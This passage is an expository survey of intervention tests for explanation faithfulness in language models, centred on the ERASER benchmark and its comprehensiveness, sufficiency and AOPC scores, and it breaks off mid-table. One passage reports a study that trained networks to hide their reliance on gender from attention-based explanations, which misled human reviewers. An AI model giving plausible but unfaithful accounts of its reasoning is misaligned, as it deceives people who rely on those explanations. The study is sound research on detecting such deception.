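# Intervention tests of faithfulness and evidence use in neural language models, and the role of the ERASER benchmark

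## What it means for a model to use part of its input

A language model takes in text and returns an output, such as a label for a document or an answer to a question. The faithfulness of an explanation is how accurately it reflects what the model relied on to produce that output. Researchers often test faithfulness by intervention, which means they change an input, a written explanation or the model itself, and record what else changes. One such test became standard with ERASER, a benchmark first released in 2019. Researchers delete the passages that supposedly explain a prediction, or keep only those passages, and measure how much the model's confidence changes.

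*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses a two-sentence film review as a running example: "This movie is great. I love it." A classifier labels the review positive. Suppose it gives that label a probability of 0.97. The classifier splits the review into tokens (words or pieces of words), converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), mixes these vectors over many layers of computation, and outputs a probability for each possible label. The probability doesn't show whether the prediction depended on *great*, *love*, or both. It might even have depended on *movie*, if that word happened to appear mostly in positive reviews in the training data. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the label in the training data without being a proper reason for it.

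A rationale is the part of an input that a person or a model offers as support for an output. For this review, it might be the words *great* and *love*. Rationales often come from an attribution method, which scores each input token by its importance to the prediction. The top-scoring tokens can then serve as the rationale.

### How attribution methods score words

At each layer, the model computes a token's new vector as a weighted average of all the tokens' vectors. These weights are called attention weights, and anyone with access to the model can read them. Lyu and colleagues find that in a classifier built on BERT, a language model from 2018, *great* and *love* get the highest average attention weights of the ordinary tokens in the second-to-last layer.

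A gradient measures how fast the output would change under a very small change to a token's vector. It can miss a feature that matters. Take a function that climbs steadily from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and stays flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the whole reason that the output is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use this example to motivate integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a straight line from a blank baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

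$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's predicted probability and $\alpha$ marks the position along the line. For the flat function, with a baseline of 0, the formula gives the input a score of 1, the full change in the output.

LIME scores the words in a text without access to the model's internals. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many copies of the text with random words removed and collect the model's prediction on each. They then fit a simple linear model to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily, and use its weights as the scores. They tried this on a classifier that told messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy, and the top words included *Posting*, *Host* and *Re*. *Posting* occurred in 22% of the training messages,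 and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had learned to use it as a shortcut.

These methods often disagree. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, ranked the words of film reviews by attention and again by gradient, using a recurrent network (a pre-Transformer design that reads a text word by word). The average rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Attention matched the effect of deleting each word individually even less well, at about 0.3. They also took a hostile review that the network scored at 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale, and built a second set of attention weights that moved the emphasis from *waste* to *was* and left the score at 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this procedure changes the weights without changing the parameters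 that compute them, so it may yield weights that no trained model would produce. Even if the objection is right, a reader with two different rationales for the same prediction still needs a way to choose between them.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that choosing the rationale that makes more sense judges its plausibility rather than its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, regardless of what the model did. In practice, according to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), researchers measure plausibility by comparing a model's highlights with those that human annotators marked, or by asking people directly.

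An explanation can have either property without the other. Lyu and colleagues imagine an "explanation" that is a printout of every weight in the model, which would be perfectly faithful but which no reader could understand. They then imagine asking people which words would sway their own judgement of a review and presenting the answers as the model's reasons. Readers would find this explanation convincing, even though it had nothing to do with the model. An odd-looking explanation is just as hard to interpret. If a method highlights *the* and *a* in a film review, readers cannot tell from the highlights alone whether the method is wrong or the model really relies on those words because of some quirk in its training data.

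Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with recidivism prediction. A judge sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If the explanation points to earlier convictions but the model relied on the defendant's neighbourhood, the judge has a seemingly good reason to accept a forecast they might otherwise have treated warily, and accepting it has legal consequences. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

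In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) produced the effect deliberately. They trained recurrent networks to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies, using data in which gender helped predict the answer. Accuracy was about 96% with the gender words present and 93% without them. For one network, they added a training penalty on attention to words such as *he* and *she*. Its accuracy did not fall, so it must still have been using gender, but its attention weights no longer showed this. Three graduate students then looked at 50 predictions from each network, with words highlighted by attention. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with ordinary highlights and none of those with manipulated highlights. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00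 on a four-point scale. Three readers is a tiny sample, though they agreed with one another almost perfectly.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also rule out gold labels, the correct answers that human annotators supply, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes do, and a measure that relies on these labels rewards explanations for matching what the model should have done.

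They also reject the seemingly more objective test of whether an explanation helps people do a task better. A system could highlight random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that came with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve. But because the highlights were random, they would not show which words the model had used.

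### The intervention principle

The remaining option is to experiment on the model, on the principle that a model uses a feature of its input only if changing that feature changes the output. This principle formalises an everyday habit that Sundararajan and colleagues point out. When people blame something on a cause, they compare what happened with what would have happened without that cause.

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its original label on input $x$, and let $x'$ be the same input with one feature changed. The effect of the change is $f(x) - f(x')$. If deleting *great* from the film review lowers the probability from 0.97 to 0.60, the effect is 0.37, and the prediction depended on the word by at least that much. If the probability stays at 0.97, that is some evidence that the model didn't use *great*, but not proof, because *love* alone may be enough to keep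 the probability high. The calculation doesn't use human opinions about the review or depend on whether the prediction was right.

Probing is a common way to inspect a model's internals. A researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's internal vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain the property, but the model doesn't necessarily use it. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested this difference by erasing properties from BERT's final vectors and checking whether BERT could still predict words. A probe could tell where phrases began with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet erasing that information left word prediction accuracy unchanged at 94%. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy from 94% to 62%. Erasing the same number of randomly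 chosen directions from the vectors cut it only to 90%, so the larger drop was mostly due to losing the part-of-speech information.

The phrase result applies to only one place in the network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have processed phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer used them by the last. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on model internals, cautions that unchanged performance does not prove that information goes unused, because the model may hold a second copy of it or reach the same answer another way. Still, the experiment shows that researchers can intervene on a model's internals as well as its input, and that finding information there is no substitute for intervening.

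There is some direct evidence that people are bad at judging which parts of a text a model used. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) studied the step-by-step text that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote while solving school arithmetic problems. They removed one earlier sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later one. If the later sentence's meaning changed, they counted the removed sentence as an influence on it. They then asked 80 people to pick the influential sentence out of four. The average score was 29%, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody reached 50%. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, the majority was right 40% of the time. People did better on DeepSeek-R1's text (38%) than on Qwen-3's (21%), so the difficulty varies with the model. Because the answer key came from removal,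 the study strictly shows that people cannot predict the effects of removal. It shows that they misjudge what the model used only if removal reveals use.

The principle leaves open which changes to make and how large an effect must be to count. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that most definitions of faithfulness are informal and proposes one that makes both choices explicit. Under this definition, attribution scores are faithful with respect to a particular model and a stated family of interventions if they predict the effects of those interventions to within a stated tolerance, and if the model's training covered inputs changed in that way. A heat map of the film review therefore can't simply be called "faithful", because it might predict the effect of masking a word very well and the effect of swapping in a synonym quite badly. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier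 proposed, less formally, treating faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property, since any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong about it somewhere.

### From classifiers to models that explain themselves

Most early work was on classifiers like the one for the film review, with a fixed set of labels and a single probability to track. Later large language models generate their answers one token at a time, so there may be no single probability that represents the whole answer, and researchers have had to adapt attribution methods to outputs of many tokens.

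A user can now give a model a company report and ask what the firm earned last year. The model may take the figure from the report or from its training, and if the two figures agree, the answer is the same either way. Someone can find out which source the model used by changing the figure in the report and asking again.

Explanations have changed even more. Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes a shift from highlighted words towards free-text explanations and chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before its answer. Free text need not quote the input, so there may be no passage to delete. It also tends to read well. Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that training makes large language models' explanations of their own behaviour plausible by default, and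 worry that a doctor might adopt a treatment plan because of such an explanation. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, argue that the tension between faithfulness and plausibility is sharper in language models than in simpler models, because language models are larger and their reasoning is more complex.

The intervention principle also applies, with a small adjustment, to a model's explanations of its answers. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a model judging a sentence about Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model picks answer A and explains that staying late comes across as generous. When the experimenter inserts one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stayed late, the model switches to B. Only that word changed, so it caused the switch, and a faithful explanation of the second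 answer has to mention it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) sets a broader standard, under which an explanation is faithful if it helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The predictions are checked against the model's behaviour on those inputs, and the observer's opinion of the explanation does not count.

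## Removal tests and the ERASER benchmark

Researchers were deleting rationales from texts more than a decade before ERASER, but they did it to train classifiers rather than to test explanations.

### Where the tests came from

Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, wanted classifiers to learn from fewer labelled examples. They started with 2,000 film reviews whose labels were already known. One of them read 1,800 of the reviews and highlighted the phrases that supported each label, between eight and nine per review on average. They then made several contrast examples from each review, each a copy with one highlighted phrase deleted. A classifier that has learned to rely on the right phrases should be less sure about the copy than about the original. Their classifier gave a review $x$ the score $w \cdot x$,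 where $w$ is a list of learned weights and a higher score means a more positive review. For a positive review with contrast copy $v$, they added a training constraint:

$$w \cdot x - w \cdot v \ge \mu$$

The constant $\mu$ sets how much the score should fall when the phrase is removed. The added constraints raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2% with 1,600 training reviews.

The left side of this inequality is nearly the same as ERASER's comprehensiveness score, but it uses a raw score instead of a probability. Zaidan and colleagues trusted the rationale and used the drop in score to correct the classifier, whereas ERASER uses the drop to judge the rationale and leaves the trained classifier unchanged. Zaidan and colleagues also noticed that deleting a phrase can leave an ungrammatical sentence, a problem that later became important. This did not matter for their classifier, which recorded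 only which words a review contained, but they warned that it could disrupt a system that analyses grammar. They suggested replacing each deleted word with a mask token (a placeholder with no meaning of its own).

The practice of removing more and more of an input came from research on images. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) used it in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* to compare heatmaps objectively. A heatmap ranks the regions of an image by their importance to a classifier. Starting with the top-ranked region, they replaced one 9-by-9-pixel square at a time with random pixel values and recorded the classifier's score for its original answer after each replacement. They stopped after 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image. If a heatmap ranks the important regions first, the score falls steeply at the start, which leaves a large area over the curve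 of scores. They called the average fall in score the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

Samek and colleagues compared each heatmap with a random ordering of the image's regions. On one of their three image collections, gradient-based heatmaps did worse than the random ordering. The classifier had been trained on a different collection, and the researchers suggested that its gradients were unreliable on images unlike its training data.

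The names "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" came from work on models that select their own rationales. In these models, a selector picks some words from the text, and a predictor predicts the label from those words alone. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) pointed out that because the two parts train together, the selector can learn to signal the label through which words it picks, a problem they called degeneration. For example, it might pick the first word of every negative text and the last word of every positive one. The predictor could then tell the label from the word's position, and the word itself would explain nothing. In one of their experiments, a review compared the look of a beer to swamp water, and the model's rationale was a full stop, the word *looks* and two copies of *no*.

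To rule out such codes, they set conditions on the rationale $R$ and on the leftover text $R^c$, where $X$ is the whole text and $Y$ is the label:

$$p(Y \mid R) = p(Y \mid X)$$

$$H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h$$

The first line is sufficiency, which means that the rationale predicts the label as well as the whole text does. The second is comprehensiveness, which means that someone who sees only the leftover text must be much less certain of the label than someone who sees the rationale. $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $h$ is a constant. A coded rationale fails the second condition because it leaves all the informative words in the leftover text. Yu and colleagues enforced this condition by training another predictor on the leftover text and rewarding the selector when that predictor failed.

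### ERASER's datasets

By 2019, researchers were testing rationales on different datasets with different measures, which made their methods hard to compare. In response, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) created *ERASER*, short for Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning. They converted seven existing datasets to a common format. In each dataset, people had marked the text that supported the correct answer. They presented the final version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics in July 2020. They hoped *ERASER* would do for interpretability what GLUE and SuperGLUE, two popular collections of language tasks, had done for general language understanding.

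| Dataset | Task | Items | Average length in tokens | Share of training text marked as rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Decide from a clinical trial report whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not significantly change an outcome | 9,900 | 4,761 | 1.3% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 10,700 | 3,583 | 6.6% |
| Movie Reviews | Label a review positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | 9.4% |
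| FEVER | Decide whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 110,200 | 327 | 20.0% |
| MultiRC | Judge whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 32,100 | 303 | 17.4% |
| CoS-E | Choose among five answers to a commonsense question | 10,900 | 28 | 26.6% |
| e-SNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 568,900 | 16 | 27.3% |

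The rationales vary as much as the texts. A marked passage is typically one or two words long in e-SNLI, but averages 110 tokens in BoolQ. In most of the datasets the rationales are whole sentences, but in the film reviews they are shorter phrases.

The marks also reflect the instructions annotators received. For e-SNLI, annotators had to highlight at least one word in the first sentence if the second followed from it, at least one word in both if the sentences contradicted each other, and words only in the second sentence if neither was the case. For the film reviews, Zaidan and colleagues told annotators that they did not need to mark everything, and that they were probably doing too much work if they went back over a paragraph to find more rationales. When four people annotated samples of the reviews, the least thorough marked an average of 5 phrases per review and the most thorough marked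 11.

These instructions produce rationales that contain enough evidence to justify the label (sufficient rationales), but not necessarily all of it (exhaustive rationales). This matters when researchers compare a model's rationale with a person's. If a reviewer praises a film in ten places and the annotator marks six, a model that highlights one of the other four will look wrong even though it has found real evidence.

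DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid for exhaustive annotations on parts of three datasets:

- For the film reviews, two fluent English speakers hired through the freelancing site Upwork annotated the 200 test reviews, at about five minutes each.
- For Evidence Inference, four medical professionals annotated 125 trial reports, at about half an hour each.
- For BoolQ, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk annotated 199 articles, with three workers per article.

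ERASER considered the other four datasets more or less exhaustively marked already. The new marks cover far more text than the original ones. In the validation data for the film reviews, the original marks cover 7.5% of the text, while the exhaustive marks, available for 50 reviews, cover 19.1%. For Evidence Inference, the share rises from 1.4% to 4.5%. ERASER calls exhaustive rationales "comprehensive", which is easy to confuse with the comprehensiveness score, a measure of how a model reacts when text is removed rather than how thoroughly a person marked the text.

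DeYoung and colleagues also checked how consistently people mark rationales, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The averages ran from 0.62 for BoolQ to 0.85 for FEVER, which they describe as substantial or better. The FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents. For the film reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own marks, which makes agreement look higher. Evidence Inference has no figure because only one professional annotated each report.

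### Comparing a model's rationale with a person's

ERASER measures both plausibility and faithfulness. For plausibility, it compares the model's rationale with the human one. DeYoung and colleagues give credit for overlap because one extra word would prevent an exact match without changing the meaning.

Suppose a review contains the phrase "the best films of the year". A person marks *the best films* and a model marks *best films of the year*. The two selections share two tokens and together cover six, so their intersection over union (IOU) is 2/6, or 0.33. ERASER counts a selection as a match only if its IOU with a human one exceeds 0.5, so this one doesn't count. IOU F1 combines the share of the model's selections that match a human one with the share of human selections that the model found.

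Token F1 compares individual tokens and ignores where selections begin and end. In the example, two of the five tokens the model selected are among the three the person selected, so precision is 2/5 (0.4) and recall is 2/3 (0.67). F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.5.

Attribution methods score every token instead of selecting some of them, so they need a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). For each possible cut-off, the tokens scoring above it are treated as the rationale, and their precision and recall give one point on the curve. AUPRC is high when the tokens that people marked rank near the top.

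### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and AOPC

To measure faithfulness, ERASER sets the human marks aside and runs the model again on altered text. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that model $m$ gives to class $j$, the class it predicted for the full text $x$. Let $r$ be the rationale, and let $x \setminus r$ be the text without it. Then:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

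$$\text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

The classifier labels the film review from earlier, "This movie is great. I love it.", positive with a probability of 0.97. Suppose the rationale is *great* and *love*. If deleting both words lowers the probability to 0.52, comprehensiveness is 0.45. If the probability is 0.95 when the model is given only those two words, sufficiency is 0.02. A good rationale has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so this one does well on both. The sufficiency score is easy to misread, because a rationale that is sufficient in the ordinary sense gets a score near zero.

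ERASER takes the names of its tests from Yu and colleagues but measures different quantities. Yu and colleagues defined their conditions by how much information a text holds about the correct label, and they trained a separate predictor to measure how much remained in the unselected text. ERASER measures an existing model's confidence in its own prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct. Its tests therefore take little compute and apply directly to the model being studied, but they require running that model on fragments of text that may not have appeared in its training data.

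When an attribution method supplies scores, someone must decide how many of the top tokens to count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues suggest using the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, point out that this rule makes scores incomparable between datasets, and that it doesn't help when a dataset has no human rationales. ERASER's alternative, adapted from Samek and colleagues, is to remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results:

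$$\text{AOPC comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{|\mathcal{B}|}\left(m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r_k)_j\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of removal levels, which is five, and $r_k$ is the set of tokens removed at level $k$. The sum starts at $k=0$, where nothing has been removed and the drop is zero.

Suppose a model labels a review positive with a confidence of 0.90, and its confidence then changes as follows:

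| Top-ranked tokens removed | Confidence | Drop from 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The drops add up to 1.52, and dividing by six gives an AOPC comprehensiveness of 0.25. Three of the five removals take out 10% of the text or less, so a ranking scores higher if it lowers the confidence early. If another ranking brought the confidence down to 0.50, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30 and 0.30, its final confidence would be the same, but it would score 0.44.

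The sufficiency version keeps the top tokens at each level instead of removing them. DeYoung and colleagues say only that they define it analogously, so it is unclear how they handle the level at which no tokens are selected, since the model would then receive no text.

Software handles these details differently. The ferret library for testing attribution methods leaves out the empty step and takes a plain average, which would turn the 0.25 in the example into 0.30. It also skips a removal level if the selected tokens are the same as at the previous level, and lets the user choose between deleting tokens and masking them. Repeated selections are likely in short texts. In a 16-token e-SNLI item, both 1% and 5% come to less than one token, whereas 1% of an average Evidence Inference report is 48 tokens. An AOPC score is therefore clear only when reported with the settings used to compute it.

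Even with the settings fixed, it is hard to say whether 0.25 is a good score. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows why, using two simple models that each add up four features. The feature weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1 when all four features are present. Each weight is exactly how much its feature contributes, so a ranking by weight is a perfect explanation of either model. Removing the features from the largest weight down lowers the first model's output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and the average of 0.90 is higher only because this model relies on fewer features.

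Trained language models differ even more. On the same dataset, Edin and colleagues found that the highest score any ranking could reach averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. They found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that compared AOPC scores across models, and warned that those studies' conclusions may be wrong. ERASER's baseline comparisons largely avoid this problem because they use the same model for different attribution methods. DeYoung and colleagues also recognised that the scores depend on the model, so they reported the scores of random rankings for reference.

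### Negative scores

Both measures can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident in its prediction after the supposed reason for it was removed. DeYoung and colleagues call this counterintuitive. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which examines language models with some of their attention layers removed, treats it as a sign that the attribution may be unfaithful.

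Negative sufficiency means that the model is more confident given the rationale alone than given the whole text. This can easily happen even when the rationale is faithful. If a favourable review includes a complaint about the ending, a rationale containing only the praise omits the evidence against the label, so the model's confidence may rise.

Researchers disagree about whether a negative sufficiency score is good. Under ERASER's rule, lower is better, so −0.15 would be better than 0. *Explainable Compliance Detection with Multi-Hop Natural Language Inference on Assurance Case Structure* (2025), which applies the measures to legal documents, treats scores close to zero as better. The code of ferret marks lower scores as better but lists zero as the best value. The choice can reverse a result. On BoolQ, LIME's rationales had an average sufficiency of −0.154 and random ones had 0.005, so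 LIME does better than random under ERASER's rule but worse if the target is zero.

### The baseline results

DeYoung and colleagues tested three attribution methods (attention, gradients and LIME) and random scores averaged over ten runs. They used a BERT-based classifier on five of the datasets. The texts in Evidence Inference and BoolQ were too long for that classifier, so they used a model with GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, for those two. Within each dataset, they applied every method to the same model, so any difference in scores came from how the tokens were ranked. The faithfulness scores below are AOPC versions.

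| Dataset | Measure | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | AUPRC (higher is better) | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| | Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| FEVER | AUPRC | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
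| | Sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
| e-SNLI | AUPRC | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |
| | Comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| | Sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, attention's explanations are more plausible than LIME's but less faithful by the removal test. Attention agrees best with the human marks, at 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, but removing LIME's top words lowers the model's confidence more, by 0.187 against 0.129 for attention's. DeYoung and colleagues read this as support for earlier findings that attention can give plausible but unfaithful explanations.

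The pattern does not hold on FEVER and e-SNLI, where LIME is ahead on all three measures, so the more faithful method by ERASER's tests is also the more plausible one. On FEVER, attention agrees with people slightly less than random scores do, and its comprehensiveness is barely above random. On e-SNLI, its sufficiency is clearly worse than random, at 0.583 against 0.487, meaning the model lost more confidence when it saw only attention's top words than when it saw randomly chosen words. Attention has the highest AUPRC on five of the seven datasets, though on one of those, CoS-E, random scores come close, at 0.594 against attention's 0.606.

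LIME has the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency on every dataset except Evidence Inference, where gradients lead on both. This is not very surprising, because LIME scores words by deleting them, so the test resembles the procedure that produced the scores. The results still show that LIME's rankings predict the effects of deletion better than attention's do.

Results on the two datasets with the longest texts, Evidence Inference and BoolQ, provide little evidence about any method. No comprehensiveness score on either dataset exceeds 0.05. The models also performed poorly on these tasks, with F1 scores of 0.43 and 0.47. DeYoung and colleagues concluded that models that perform poorly on a task tend to rank tokens poorly, with only marginal differences between methods.

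### Why select-then-predict models were exempt

ERASER also includes models that select text and then predict from the selection alone, like those that Yu and colleagues studied. One is the original design, which Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced in 2016. Another, BERT-to-BERT, trains one BERT model to find the rationale and a second to predict the label from it.

DeYoung and colleagues did not give these models comprehensiveness or sufficiency scores. They considered the rationales faithful by construction because the predictor never receives the rest of the text, though they noted in a footnote that this assumes the selector and predictor are independent. If they are not, the selector can encode the answer in its choice of words, as in Yu and colleagues' example of degeneration. Researchers have since disputed whether these models should be exempt from the scores.

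These models therefore have scores only for accuracy and for agreement with people, and the two often diverge. On e-SNLI, the 2016 design reached a task F1 of 0.90 without training on human rationales, but its token F1 against those rationales was only 0.38. BERT-to-BERT, which was trained on them, had a token F1 of 0.70 and a task F1 of 0.73. Training on human rationales usually made a model's selections agree more with people's, but DeYoung and colleagues saw no strong link between this agreement and better predictions.

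The measures of agreement with people can also diverge. On the film reviews, the 2016 design trained without rationales had a token F1 of 0.32 but an IOU F1 of 0.01, so it found many of the right words but hardly ever a whole phrase. On MultiRC and CoS-E, its training failed and it scored zero on both measures.

### What DeYoung and colleagues did not claim

DeYoung and colleagues made limited claims for their measures. They described them as simple, called the best way to measure faithfulness an open question, and said they did not claim to have found the best metrics for rationales. They promised a leaderboard but said readers should think of it as a "results board", since they did not favour any one measure. A model could do well on agreement with people and badly on comprehensiveness, and ERASER has no overall score that weighs one against the other.

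DeYoung and colleagues published ERASER's test answers, partly because they did not regard the choice of metrics as settled. Benchmark designers often keep such answers secret so that nobody can tune a system to them, and DeYoung and colleagues planned to collect hidden test data later.

The ERASER paper also reports limitations of the benchmark. All the datasets are in English. On datasets without exhaustive human rationales, recall is only a rough guide to whether a model found all the evidence. None of the baseline models worked on every dataset without changes, because the texts and rationales differ so much in length. The researchers could not run the BERT version of the 2016 design on the larger datasets, and their simplest pipeline could select only whole sentences, so it was unsuitable for datasets where rationales are a few words long.

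### Use in 2025 and 2026

Despite these caveats, comprehensiveness and sufficiency became standard measures. Palikhe and colleagues call them "two widely adopted metrics" in their 2025 survey of explainable language models. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) chose them on the grounds that the literature recognises them as reliable and effective, a stronger endorsement than DeYoung and colleagues gave their own work. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) used sufficiency to study whether human rationales can help improve models, a question close to one Zaidan and colleagues asked in 2007.

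Many later studies changed what they remove. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) reports the AOPC scores and "soft" versions of them, which randomly blank out parts of each token's vector instead of deleting whole tokens. A token with a higher importance score keeps more of its vector in the sufficiency test and loses more in the comprehensiveness test. *EvalxNLP* (2025), a software framework for comparing attribution methods, uses only the soft versions because its developers consider deleting whole tokens inaccurate.

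*Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026) describes Cedar, a system that cites dozens of features from a patient's record to support a forecast. Deleting them all at once would remove most of the record, so the researchers mask one feature at a time and report the effect of removing them together as a separate curve.

Other papers measure the effect differently. Sun counts how often the predicted label changes. In the worked example above, if the review can only be positive or negative, the label changes at the last two removals, when confidence falls to 0.40 and 0.30. The earlier fall from 0.90 to 0.60 is not counted. This method doesn't need the model's probabilities, but it misses words whose removal lowers confidence without changing the label.

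Models that generate text may have no label to track. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removes sentences from the prompt, has the model generate new text, and uses a separate language model to judge whether that text still supports the original statement. The comprehensiveness test is of limited use here because a model can often produce a plausible statement from memory after the evidence is removed.

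The direction of the scores has also changed, so a reader comparing sufficiency scores from two papers first needs to check whether higher or lower is better. The Cedar researchers report sufficiency as $1 - |\Delta p|$, where $\Delta p$ is the change in probability, so that higher is better for both measures. This formula also avoids negative scores, since it penalises a rise in confidence as much as a fall. The study of generated text treats high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness as better, the opposite of ERASER on both measures. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), which studies models that explain their predictions in a different language from the input text, also treats higher sufficiency as better, but only if comprehensiveness does not fall. When sufficiency rises and comprehensiveness falls, its researchers suspect that the model is citing passages that summarise the text well rather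 than those the prediction depended on.

Even under ERASER's own definitions, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. Suppose a model is 95% confident that the review "I did not hate it. Great cast, wonderful music" is positive, and we compare two one-word rationales, *great* and *not*. Deleting *great* barely changes the model's confidence, because *wonderful* remains, but *great* on its own is enough for a confident positive label. Deleting *not* changes the first sentence to "I did hate it", so confidence falls sharply, but *not* on its own gives the model almost no information. Comprehensiveness therefore ranks *not* higher, while sufficiency ranks *great* higher. Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither measure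 is simply the correct one, and that the choice between them must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation.

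## Arguments about what a removal test can prove

To draw conclusions about a model from a removal test, researchers need two assumptions. The first is that if the model used a word, deleting it changes the output. The second is that if deleting a word changes the output, the model used it. A low comprehensiveness score counts against a rationale only if the first assumption holds, and a high score counts in its favour only if the second does. Neither assumption always holds, even for very simple models.

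### Redundant words and words that work together

A hypothetical either-word model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive if it contains *excellent* or *superb*, and 0.10 otherwise. A hypothetical both-words model gives 0.95 if the review contains both *not* and *bad*, as in "not bad", and 0.10 otherwise. Each model reads a review that contains both of its words, so each starts at 0.95. The table gives ERASER's two scores for some possible rationales, with *the* standing for any word that the model ignores.

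| Model | Rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-word | *excellent* | 0 | 0 |
| | *excellent*, *superb* | 0.85 | 0 |
| | *the* | 0 | 0.85 |
| Both-words | *not* | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| | *not*, *bad* | 0.85 | 0 |
| | *the* | 0 | 0.85 |

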